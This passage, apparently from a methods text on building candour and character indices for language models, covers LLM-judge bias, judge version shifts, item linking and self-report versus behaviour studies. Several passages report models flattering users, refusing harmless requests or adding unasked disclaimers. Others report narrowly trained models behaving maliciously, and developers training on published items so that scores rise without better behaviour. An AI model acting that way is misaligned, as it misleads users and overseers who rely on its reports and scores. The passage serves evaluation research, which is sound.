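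In the earlier example, two teams weighted kindness and deference differently, and their indices correlated only .50. If those weights had come from two groups of models, the composite would probably have failed the compositional step. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, as Henseler and colleagues warn, the tests can miss real differences, which is a serious risk when a group contains only a dozen models.

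The candour index passes the compositional step automatically. Its weights are fixed, so both sets of scores are identical and correlate exactly 1 whatever the models do. Unequal means are not a problem either, because a difference between models is what the company is looking for. What it still has to show is that each component is scored alike for every model. If bᵢ is the systematic error in a model's score on component i, then, apart from chance,

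published gap = accurate gap + Σ wᵢ(bᵢ for A − bᵢ for B)

If the company scores A 8 points too high on a single component and makes no other mistakes, that alone produces a two-point lead.

### Refusals and response formats

Different models might not answer the same questions. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. They recorded an answer as missing if repeated attempts produced no valid option. The share of missing answers ranged from 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. The share was 16.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same developer as Flash-Lite.

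The missing answers were not random. One extraversion scale was missing 35.6 per cent of its answers, but the scales for dominance and sadistic impulse were each missing less than 3.4 per cent. If a researcher averages only the answers she gets, she may be comparing composites made of different items.

The builder of a behavioural index has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model receives 35 drafts, criticises 21 honestly, overpraises 7 and declines to comment on the other 7. Its score is 75 if the company ignores the refusals, 60 if it counts them as lapses and 80 if it counts them as candid. The company defined candour as telling users what they would want to know, so a refusal to assess a draft should normally count as a lapse. If a definition doesn't settle the question, the builder can calculate the scores each way and check whether the models' ranking changes.

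Response format is harder to equalise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that self-report scores depend on the order of the options and the direction of the scale, and that paraphrased prompts can give one model nearly opposite profiles. Meyer and colleagues found that models differ in their response biases, so giving every model the same format is not enough. The paper also cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models, so it could look like a difference in character when a strong model is compared with a weak one. A builder can test every model in several formats and check whether the ranking holds in each.

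### Judges that favour their relatives

An LLM judge may score an answer too generously because something in it is familiar. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names is not a remedy. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

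Judges may also favour other models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No model judged its own answers. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 points overall. Comparing how often each judge supported its own family and the others was misleading, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. That comparison made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi look impartial.

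Quality could still explain some of this, but the effect did not shrink when they controlled for the verdicts of two human annotators. This check is imperfect because the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiar wording may explain more. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

Other studies have found less favouritism. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.8 percentage points less favourable to its own family than the other judges were. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges and found no consistent advantage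 for either family. On a measure of task accuracy, each judge gave its own model a slightly higher score than the other did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

Since the bias varies so much, a builder cannot subtract a standard correction. A panel of judges from different families helps, but a model with no relative on the panel is at a disadvantage. With four equally weighted judges, an 8-point bonus from a family's own judge raises its overall score by about 2 points, as much as A's lead over B. It would be better to use judges unrelated to any of the models and to have people check the comparisons that the decision depends on.

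### Items that favour one family

Even with an impartial judge, some items may suit one model family better than another. In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning when respondents at the same overall level but from different groups have different chances of passing it.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much this affects close rankings. They used five ability benchmarks and five families of open models, so their results are only indirect evidence about character indices. In their model,

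log-odds of a correct answer = a + b + δ

where a depends on how the model's abilities match the item, b is how easy the item is, and δ (delta) is the remaining advantage or disadvantage for the model's family.

They split the models' owners into two equal groups. In each combination of subject and difficulty, they used the first group's models to find the half of the items on which δ varied least between families, and kept only those items. They weighted these items to preserve the benchmark's original mix, rescored the second group's models, and then swapped the groups. For comparison, they made 1,000 random selections of the same length and mix.

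The table covers pairs of models from different families that were originally within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed, selected items | Order reversed, random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

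The overall rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least .900 on every benchmark. But on four of the five benchmarks, the selected items reversed far more near ties than random items did. On WinoGrande, random selection alone reversed about a third of them. No model family gained consistently across benchmarks. On the same four benchmarks, near ties between models in the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection, so differences between families explain only part of the effect.

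Zheng and Yang do not claim that their selected items make a better test. Removing items that favour one model family from a composite may remove part of what the index is supposed to cover. Suppose one family does unusually well on tasks about foreign currency. The tasks belong in the candour index if its models do admit more of their currency mistakes, but if the judge is just misreading the other families' currency tables, the company should correct the scoring. Items that differ by family can also be a sign that a component combines several behaviours, as in the HarmBench comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

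### Orders that don't depend on the weights

Suppose the scoring is fair and the company tests a third model, C, which scores 95, 85, 40 and 85. C beats A on every component, so it dominates A. Any set of non-negative weights will rank C at least as high as A, and so will the geometric mean. A bookkeeper and an auditor who disagree about the weights can still agree that C is the better choice. They might change their minds if the company added a component on which A did better.

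Neither A nor C dominates B, which is better at admitting its mistakes. If the other three components have equal weights, the order depends on the weight w given to admitting mistakes. The point at which B overtakes A, 1.21 times the weight of each other component, corresponds to a w of about .29. C is ahead of B by a total of 61 points on the other three components and behind by 28 on this one, so C leads when

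61(1 − w)/3 > 28w

which is true when w is below about .42.

| Weight on admitting mistakes | Order |
|---|---|
| Below .29 | C, A, B |
| .29 to .42 | C, B, A |
| Above .42 | B, C, A |

If the other weights can also vary, A always scores higher than B when the weight on admitting mistakes is below .24, and B always scores higher when it is above about .37. Between those values, the order depends on how the builder divides the remaining weight.

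The company can therefore report a range of ranks for each model instead of a single order. If its staff agree that admitting mistakes deserves a weight between .25 and .40, and that the other components deserve equal weights, C ranks first at every weight in that range, while A and B each rank second or third. The staff should agree on the range of weights before seeing the scores.

### When a gap is larger than its error

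These ranges still leave out measurement error in the scores. With four components and independent errors, one of two equally candid models would lead on every component by chance one time in eight, and so would appear to dominate the other.

With 35 tasks per component and the errors assumed earlier, the gap between two models' indices has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A gap must be about twice that, or roughly 11 points, to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Under equal weights, Model C leads A by 6.25 points and B by 8.25, so both leads could be due to chance. In the table below, a model's best possible rank is one place below all the models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is one place above all those clearly behind. More tasks would narrow the range between the two.

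| Tasks per component | Gap needed | Rank of C | Rank of A | Rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11.1 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 120 | 6.0 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| 1,100 | 1.98 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The company can detect smaller gaps between models, without adding tasks, by giving every model the same tasks. When two models tend to fail the same difficult tasks, some of the error in the difference between their scores cancels. If their errors correlate at .5, the gap needed to distinguish them with 35 tasks falls from 11.1 points to 7.8, which would separate C from B but not from A.

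A leaderboard needs a stricter standard because it makes many comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally candid, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5 per cent level. Even with 1,100 tasks per component, the company could be very confident in a two-point lead that came entirely from a judge favouring one model.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the results for each item, because totals hide faulty items and mismatches between what a test measures and what it is called. Its OpenEval archive already contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Published test items may end up in training data, but a company worried about this could release the score for each item and keep the items private. At the least, it should publish each model's profile so that readers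 can apply their own weights.

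## Can an index compare versions of a model, or one model across contexts?

A published profile is just as useful when a company compares two versions of a model. Suppose a developer updates the assistant that the bookkeepers use, and the company runs the candour index on both versions.

| Component | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Says when it is unsure | 60 | 80 |
| Corrects users' mistakes | 60 | 70 |
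| Admits its own mistakes | 60 | 60 |
| Criticises users' work honestly | 60 | 30 |
| Equally weighted mean | 60 | 60 |

The new version has the same total score, but it admits doubt more often and flatters users much more. Each version does better than the other on at least one component, so whether the update is an improvement depends on the weights. With 35 tasks per component and the errors assumed earlier, a change in one component is significant if it is at least about 22 points. The company can therefore be fairly sure of the 30-point fall in honest criticism, but not quite of the 20-point rise in admitting doubt.

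Some answers will differ between runs even if nobody has updated the model. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions three times in each of many personas. On average, two runs gave the same answer 70.5 per cent of the time, and all three runs agreed 57.9 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of answers change after an update, the cause may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. A team can check by running the old version twice and seeing whether the old and new versions differ more than those two runs do.

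### When the judge changes too

Suppose that an old version scored 62 last year and its successor scores 67 this year, but the company replaced its LLM judge in between. The company gives the old version's saved transcripts to the new judge, which scores them 66. Four of the five points therefore came from the judge and one from the model. The company can make this comparison even if the developer has withdrawn the old version, because it needs only the transcripts.

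Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They tested two families of judges on pairs of answers with known preferences and compared each judge with the next one up in its family. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. A company that switches to a newer judge may therefore change its scores without making them more accurate.

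A newer judge isn't necessarily stricter either. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new releases of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

| Judge | What changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | Mostly a shift, so recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals (by .80 SD), more lenient on strong ones (by .43 SD) | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
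| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Gemma result is why the company should rescore its old transcripts instead of subtracting a fixed four points from every new score. If the new version's responses are better, a correction calculated from the old responses may be wrong for the new ones. The Mistral result is more dangerous because it is easy to overlook. The new judge still wrote comments specific to each proposal, but its scores would make almost any two versions look equal.

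Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 judge calls on examples of known quality before switching judges. They set the thresholds for this test after seeing some of their data, so they tried it on later pairs of judges. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test indicated that recalibration was needed. On a larger set of proposals, the two judges' scores fell on different sides of the cut-off 33 per cent of the time. Recalibration reduced this to 19 per cent, which is still a lot for an index that counts passes and failures.

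Rescoring can also give two different estimates of the gain. If the old judge is still available and scores the new version's transcripts 65, the gain is three points on the old judge's scores and one point on the new judge's. The judges are applying different standards, and the company has to decide which is closer to its definition of candour, preferably by having people score some transcripts from both versions.

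The company might not know that its judge has changed, because a provider can update a model without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of responses that people have already scored and has the current judge rescore them one at a time at regular intervals. Updates to the assistant can't affect these old responses, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

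Li replaced one Gemini judge with another in 60 runs, and the method identified the judge as the cause every time. When the judge received a stricter scoring prompt instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test whenever a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's fixed set of responses could still miss a change in how the judge scores a style that only the new version uses, so people should occasionally score recent responses as well.

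### When the items change

A character index needs new tasks from time to time, because old ones go out of date or end up in training data. Price statisticians have a similar problem when shoppers stop buying something in the basket. In a chained price index, they price the old and new baskets in the same period, then apply later price changes in the new basket to the level the old one had reached. A character index can be linked in the same way with an overlap run, which tests at least one version of the model on both the old and new tasks.

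| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 66 | 58 |
| Version 3 | not tested | 61 |

Anyone who compares version 2's old score of 66 with version 3's 61 will think that candour has fallen by five points. But version 2 found the new tasks harder, and version 3 is three points ahead of it on the same tasks. Its linked score is therefore 66 + 3 = 69. (A price index would multiply by the ratio of the two prices, but adding the difference is simpler for scores from 0 to 100.)

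This result depends on the version used as the link. Suppose version 1 scored 62 on the old tasks and 58 on the new ones. Linking through version 1 would give version 3 a score of 65 instead of 69. The difference could arise because the developer trained version 2 on the old tasks, which would make it a poor link.

Linking through several versions is safer, and it is easier with language models than with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that people can rarely answer every item in a large test, while language models can, so the same models can link all the sets of items. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues link through items instead, keeping the estimated properties of earlier items fixed and placing each new dataset on the same scale.

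Errors accumulate across links. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the links alone give a score that depends on four of them an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) calculates the link many times, once for each of many plausible sets of item properties, and carries the uncertainty into later comparisons. If the old versions are still available, the company can avoid a long chain by running them all on the newest tasks.

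These methods come from ability testing and assume that the old and new items measure the same thing. The builder of a composite has to defend that assumption by comparing the tasks' content. If the company replaces last year's invoices with this year's, linking the scores makes sense. If it adds a component for reporting unfinished work, it has defined a different index, and an overlap run can't make the old scores include behaviour that nobody tested. It should then start a new series and, where possible, retest older versions.

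### When developers train on the items

Suppose the company has 35 published and 35 private tasks that test whether a model admits mistakes, and the current version scores 60 on both sets. The developer trains the next version on the published tasks. That version scores 95 on the published tasks but only 65 on the private ones.

The published tasks were useful because they represented the bookkeepers' other requests, but they no longer represent those requests once the developer has trained on them. Scores on the private tasks suggest that only 5 of the 35 points reflect better behaviour in the rest of the domain. If the component is just the average over the published tasks, it has risen by 35 points, but that doesn't mean bookkeepers will notice a 35-point improvement.

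Developers can also optimise for the judge. Zhang and Yang cite several 2026 studies to support the claim that people or models can exploit imperfect judges. In their own experiment, six rounds of revising proposals using a judge's feedback produced no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. But the experiment was small, and six revisions optimise for a judge much less than training does.

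Self-report items may be especially easy to improve without changing behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), giving models a persona made their self-descriptions more stable, much more so for openness, but the self-descriptions did not match behaviour correspondingly better. Because the personas came from prompts, this is only indirect evidence about training.

Narrow training can also affect much more than the targeted behaviour. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, behaved maliciously in response to unrelated prompts. Training a model to admit mistakes might make it more candid in general, or it might make it apologise for mistakes it hasn't made. To find out which, the company has to test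 behaviour that the published tasks don't cover. It should keep some tasks private, replace them regularly and report scores on the private and published tasks separately.

### Weighting contexts by use

A single version may behave differently in chat, where a user reads every reply, and in long agent tasks, where it takes many steps by itself. If the score in context c is S꜀ and the share of use in that context is p꜀, the index across contexts is

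I = Σ p꜀S꜀

Suppose Model A scores 80 in chat and 40 in long agent tasks, while Model B scores 60 and 55.

| Share of use in chat | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 59 |
| 20% | 48 | 56 |

A scores higher whenever chat makes up more than about 43 per cent of use. A firm whose bookkeepers mostly ask questions should choose A, and a firm that hands over a whole month's accounts should choose B. The two firms' rankings don't contradict each other, because the mix of contexts is part of the index's definition, just like the component weights.

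The mix can also change between versions. Suppose an update raises A's scores to 82 in chat and 44 in agent tasks, while the bookkeepers reduce chat from 80 to 50 per cent of their use. The index falls from 72 to 63 even though the model has improved in both contexts. With the original mix, it would have risen to 74.4. The company should keep the mix fixed to check whether the model has improved, and use the current mix to measure the candour of the responses its staff now receive.

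Contexts, like components, should get extra weight when lapses in them do more harm. Agent tasks may need extra weight if nobody checks the agent's work.

### Wording, order and conversation history

Chat and agent work differ in ways that matter to users, but scores can also change with the wording of a question or the order of the items, which shouldn't matter. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, first with each item in a fresh conversation and then with all the earlier questions and answers still in view. They tried three wordings of each item and, separately, three orders of the answer options, with randomness turned off. The table shows the percentage of items that received the same score all three times.

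| Model | Rewording, no history | Rewording, with history | Option order, no history | Option order, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 60 | 12 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 85 | 45 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58 | 65 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 | 65 | 24 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 51 | 8 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 73 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 | 63 | 54 | 67 |

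When the researchers repeated identical prompts without history, 84 to 100 per cent of items got the same score, so randomness explains little of the disagreement. The agreement measure is strict because it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. History increased agreement in 12 of the 14 comparisons in the table, but when the researchers varied the instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 52.5 per cent without history to 32.5 per cent with it.

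More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. Sandhan and colleagues think models treat their earlier answers as examples to follow. They tested this by changing every earlier answer to "neither accurate nor inaccurate", an option the models normally chose only two or three times in 120. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Item order also affected Gemini and Llama much more than the GPT models, especially when items on the same trait were grouped together.

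History also changed the trait scores, most for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. To see which set of scores was more representative, the researchers had these two models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. With history, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers. This improvement is small and was measured in role-play. When a model answers as itself, the better score is the one from the context the index is meant to cover.

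Tosato and colleagues tested more models, including newer ones. In their main experiments, they gave 23 open models the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They used 250 random item orders and 100 paraphrases of each item, again with sampling randomness off. Larger models gave more stable answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above .3 on individual five-point items. Rewriting the items to suit language models did not make the answers more stable.

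They conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. The figures don't quite support this, because they describe single self-report items, not averages or behaviour. Averaging several items would cancel some of the variation unless the items all move together, which could happen when a model can see its earlier answers.

Conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. An earlier study by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, *Personality at Scale*, found that history made large models' answers less variable only when the questions were asked one at a time. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, though it might be expected to have the opposite effect.

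Published findings differ on how serious the problem is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' scores varied more than people's, both across repeats of a test and across rewordings of it. Sandhan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that found questionnaire scores largely robust to changes in the prompt. A builder comparing two versions of a model can avoid much of this disagreement by testing both with the same set of wordings and orders, averaging the results and reporting the spread.

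Repeating a test in fresh conversations won't reveal changes during a long one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and answered a symptom questionnaire. Across 50 separate runs, scores varied by only 2 to 4 per cent on average for five of the six models. But when the researchers added a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges, scores rose over the conversation in four of the five models tested this way.

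Self-reports can also miss such changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with observers' ratings at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. For the most intense personas, the self-reports rose by only .20 points, while the observers' ratings fell by between 2.7 and 4 points, depending on the prompt format. If the bookkeepers have long conversations with the assistant, the company needs to sample its behaviour late in those conversations as well as at the start.

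### Reporting contexts separately

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of stability across contexts. Rank-order stability is high when respondents keep the same order relative to one another, and ipsative stability is high when each respondent's own scores keep the same order. Models played characters, held conversations on different topics and then answered a questionnaire about values. All the models had lower rank-order stability than people.

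Low stability of either kind is a reason to report scores separately for each context. If models swap ranks between contexts, as A and B do, no single ranking suits every user. If a model's profile changes shape, with more flattery in chat and more mistakes it doesn't admit in agent tasks, its average profile may not describe its behaviour in either context.

A company that knows its own mix of uses can still use one total. If chat makes up 70 to 90 per cent of its use, A leads throughout. If chat's share could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, the lead changes within that range, and the company should look at the chat and agent scores separately. A public leaderboard should publish the score for each context because its readers have many different mixes. Separate scores are also needed when a poor score in one context would be unacceptable whatever the average, as A's 40 in agent tasks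 might be.

Separate scores still don't show that the context caused the difference. Model A may score 40 in agent tasks because long tasks contain mistakes that are harder to notice, rather than because it becomes less candid when it works alone. To compare one model fairly across contexts, the company would have to put the same mistakes into both, for example by planting the same wrong total in a chat and halfway through an agent task.

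## Can an index predict what a model will do?

A company that has chosen a model also wants to know how it will behave next month. An index can help in two ways. If its tasks are a random sample of the situations the model will face, the score estimates how the model will behave in them. If the index has correlated with some later outcome across many models, the company can use the correlation to predict that outcome for another model. Both methods can work even if no underlying trait produces the behaviour.

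### Predicting by sampling

Suppose the company draws 200 customer-support chats at random from those its assistant handled last month, and people who read them find flattery in 24, or 12 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval is

.12 ± 1.96 × √(.12 × .88 / 200) = .12 ± .045

The assistant therefore flattered users in roughly 7.5 to 16.5 per cent of last month's support chats. The same range is a reasonable prediction for next month if the company keeps the same version and system prompt and its customers ask for similar things. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the flattery has one cause or 24.

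The interval allows only for chance. If an LLM judge replaces the readers and catches every case of flattery but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest chats, the measured rate will be 12 per cent when the true rate is about 7.4 per cent. The formula also assumes that the chats are independent. If they come from 20 customers with ten chats each, and some customers receive much more flattery than others, the interval should be wider.

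*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) works through a careful version of this method with invented results. A law firm wants an assistant to draft memos on two questions of employment law: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3 per cent of memos after a lawyer's review. It samples 200 requests on each question, no more than one per client file, and calculates one-sided 95 per cent bounds.

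| Requests | Defective memos after review | Bound on the true rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Acceptable |
| Termination clause, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Unacceptable |

If the firm had pooled the two questions, it would have found 19 defects in 400 memos, or 4.75 per cent, and might have rejected an acceptable use along with an unacceptable one.

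Measuring rare behaviour requires much larger samples. If the company finds no insults in 200 chats, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, which would mean 150 insults in 10,000 chats.

The support chats alone don't show how often the company's coding agents flatter users, even if the agents run on the same version of the model. To apply the 12 per cent figure to the agents, the company would need evidence for a further assumption, such as that the model flatters programmers as often as it flatters customers.

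### Predicting from a correlation

Suppose a company finds that a candour index correlates .60, across 30 models, with auditors' ratings of the same models six months later. The company can then expect a high-scoring model to earn better ratings, but its predictions will be rough. A correlation of r multiplies the typical prediction error by √(1 − r²), which is .80 here, so the typical error will be only 20 per cent smaller than if the company had ignored the index and predicted the average rating for every model.

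The correlation describes those 30 models, and next year's models may be different. If every developer starts training for candour and the spread of scores halves, the correlation falls from .60 to .35, even if a one-point difference on the index still corresponds to the same difference in ratings.

The correlation could also come from the models' ages. Suppose the index and the ratings each correlate .7 with release date but have no other connection. They would still correlate .7 × .7 = .49 across models of all ages, but not at all among models released together. A correlation of .7 with release date is realistic, at least for capabilities. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind a leaderboard's benchmark scores. A buyer choosing among this month's models should therefore check that the index predicts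 the outcome among models of a similar age, and check again when a new generation arrives.

A correlation across models can't predict which of a model's replies will be flattering, because the model's index score is the same in every chat. Reynolds makes a similar point about a law firm that tests only one system and so can't learn whether benchmark scores predict defects. Predicting individual replies would require variables that differ from chat to chat, such as whether the user is showing off their own work.

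### Self-reports and behaviour across 25 models

Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than sampling its behaviour, so it would be useful if models' descriptions of themselves correlated with what they do. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026. The test used items written for language models, so that a failure could not be explained by questions that don't suit them, such as ones about parties.

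He wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. In 240 of them the model rates a statement about itself, and in the other 60 it chooses among four responses to a situation. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. A factor analysis of the rated statements led Contreras to keep 100 of them, which form five scales:

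- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusing ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** original, confident and opinionated answers
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

Each scale had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93. The same five factors appeared in both halves of the runs, although a strict five-factor model fitted the data poorly.

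Contreras collected five replies from each model to each of 20 ordinary user requests, 2,500 replies in all. The requests gave the models occasion to show the habits but did not require them. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities. Three LLM judges each rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

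| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low correlation, because Contreras estimates that they were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, depending on the scale. People agreed most about guardedness, but models' descriptions of their own guardedness didn't predict the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

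Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 71 per cent of the maximum that the measures' reliability would allow, but the interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only .12 with the number of words in a reply, and Contreras suggests that the scale tracks unrequested additions rather than length. He calculates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

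The responsiveness result is a reason for caution about LLM judges. Self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, so a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it worked fairly well. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with people's ratings only to .26. The judges' closer agreement with the self-reports remained when Contreras controlled for reply length and formatting. The difference between the two correlations is significant (p = .04), but this was a single test, uncorrected for the other comparisons he could have made.

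The study is good evidence against a moderate average correlation, but weaker evidence about any one scale; the interval for boldness reaches .47. Some habits may also have had little chance to appear in twenty requests. Contreras found that the rated statements and the situational items about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. Part of the gap may therefore come from how models answer rating scales and not from self-description in general.

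### Why other studies disagree

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, also from June 2026, reports correlations as high as .67. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues gave 11 models four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of conformity to other people's answers (their measure of sycophancy), a test of honesty about the model's own confidence, and a test of implicit stereotypes. Each model also answered items about the specific behaviour in each task, such as whether it intended to flip cards carefully in this game. The researchers ran the items and the task first in the same conversation and then in separate ones.

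| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Specific questions helped predict behaviour. In the same conversation, no Big Five trait correlated above .07 with honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking. This fits the evidence Kocielnik and colleagues cite from humans, whose broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a particular behaviour, while their stated intentions correlate at about .47.

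Putting the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation can mislead, because the questionnaire apparently changed the sycophancy it was supposed to predict. A model's sycophancy with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to its sycophancy without it (−.02), whereas its implicit bias was almost identical in the two cases (.98). Customers don't begin a chat by giving the assistant a questionnaire, so the correlations from separate conversations are the relevant ones for a company. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks.

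The implicit-bias correlation is negative because models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. A correlation of −.66 is as useful for prediction as one of .66, provided it stays negative in new runs.

Even the figures from separate conversations don't contradict Contreras, who compared different models. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each correlation within one model, across 54 combinations of settings such as the system prompt and the level of randomness. Both kinds of result can be true of the same data, as an invented example shows.

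| | Self-rated caution | Observed caution |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, first prompt | 2 | 4 |
| Model X, second prompt | 3 | 5 |
| Model Y, first prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Model Y, second prompt | 5 | 3 |

Within each model, the prompt that raises self-rated caution also raises observed caution. But Y rates its own caution higher than X does, even though Y behaves less cautiously. A developer adjusting one model's prompt could use these self-reports, but a company using them to choose the more cautious model would wrongly pick Y.

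Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made a third kind of comparison, testing whether the values and traits a model scores highest on are also the ones its replies favour. For eight open models, they calculated the probability of each of 520 prepared replies to 104 real questions. An earlier study with 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular values or Big Five traits.

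Two questionnaires about the same qualities ranked them similarly, with average rank correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. The questionnaires agreed much less with reply probabilities, at .28 to .31 for values and .11 to .26 for traits. The figures for single models range from −.80 to .90 and are unstable because there are only five traits to rank. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so the low agreement is probably not because the replies and questionnaires are about different things.

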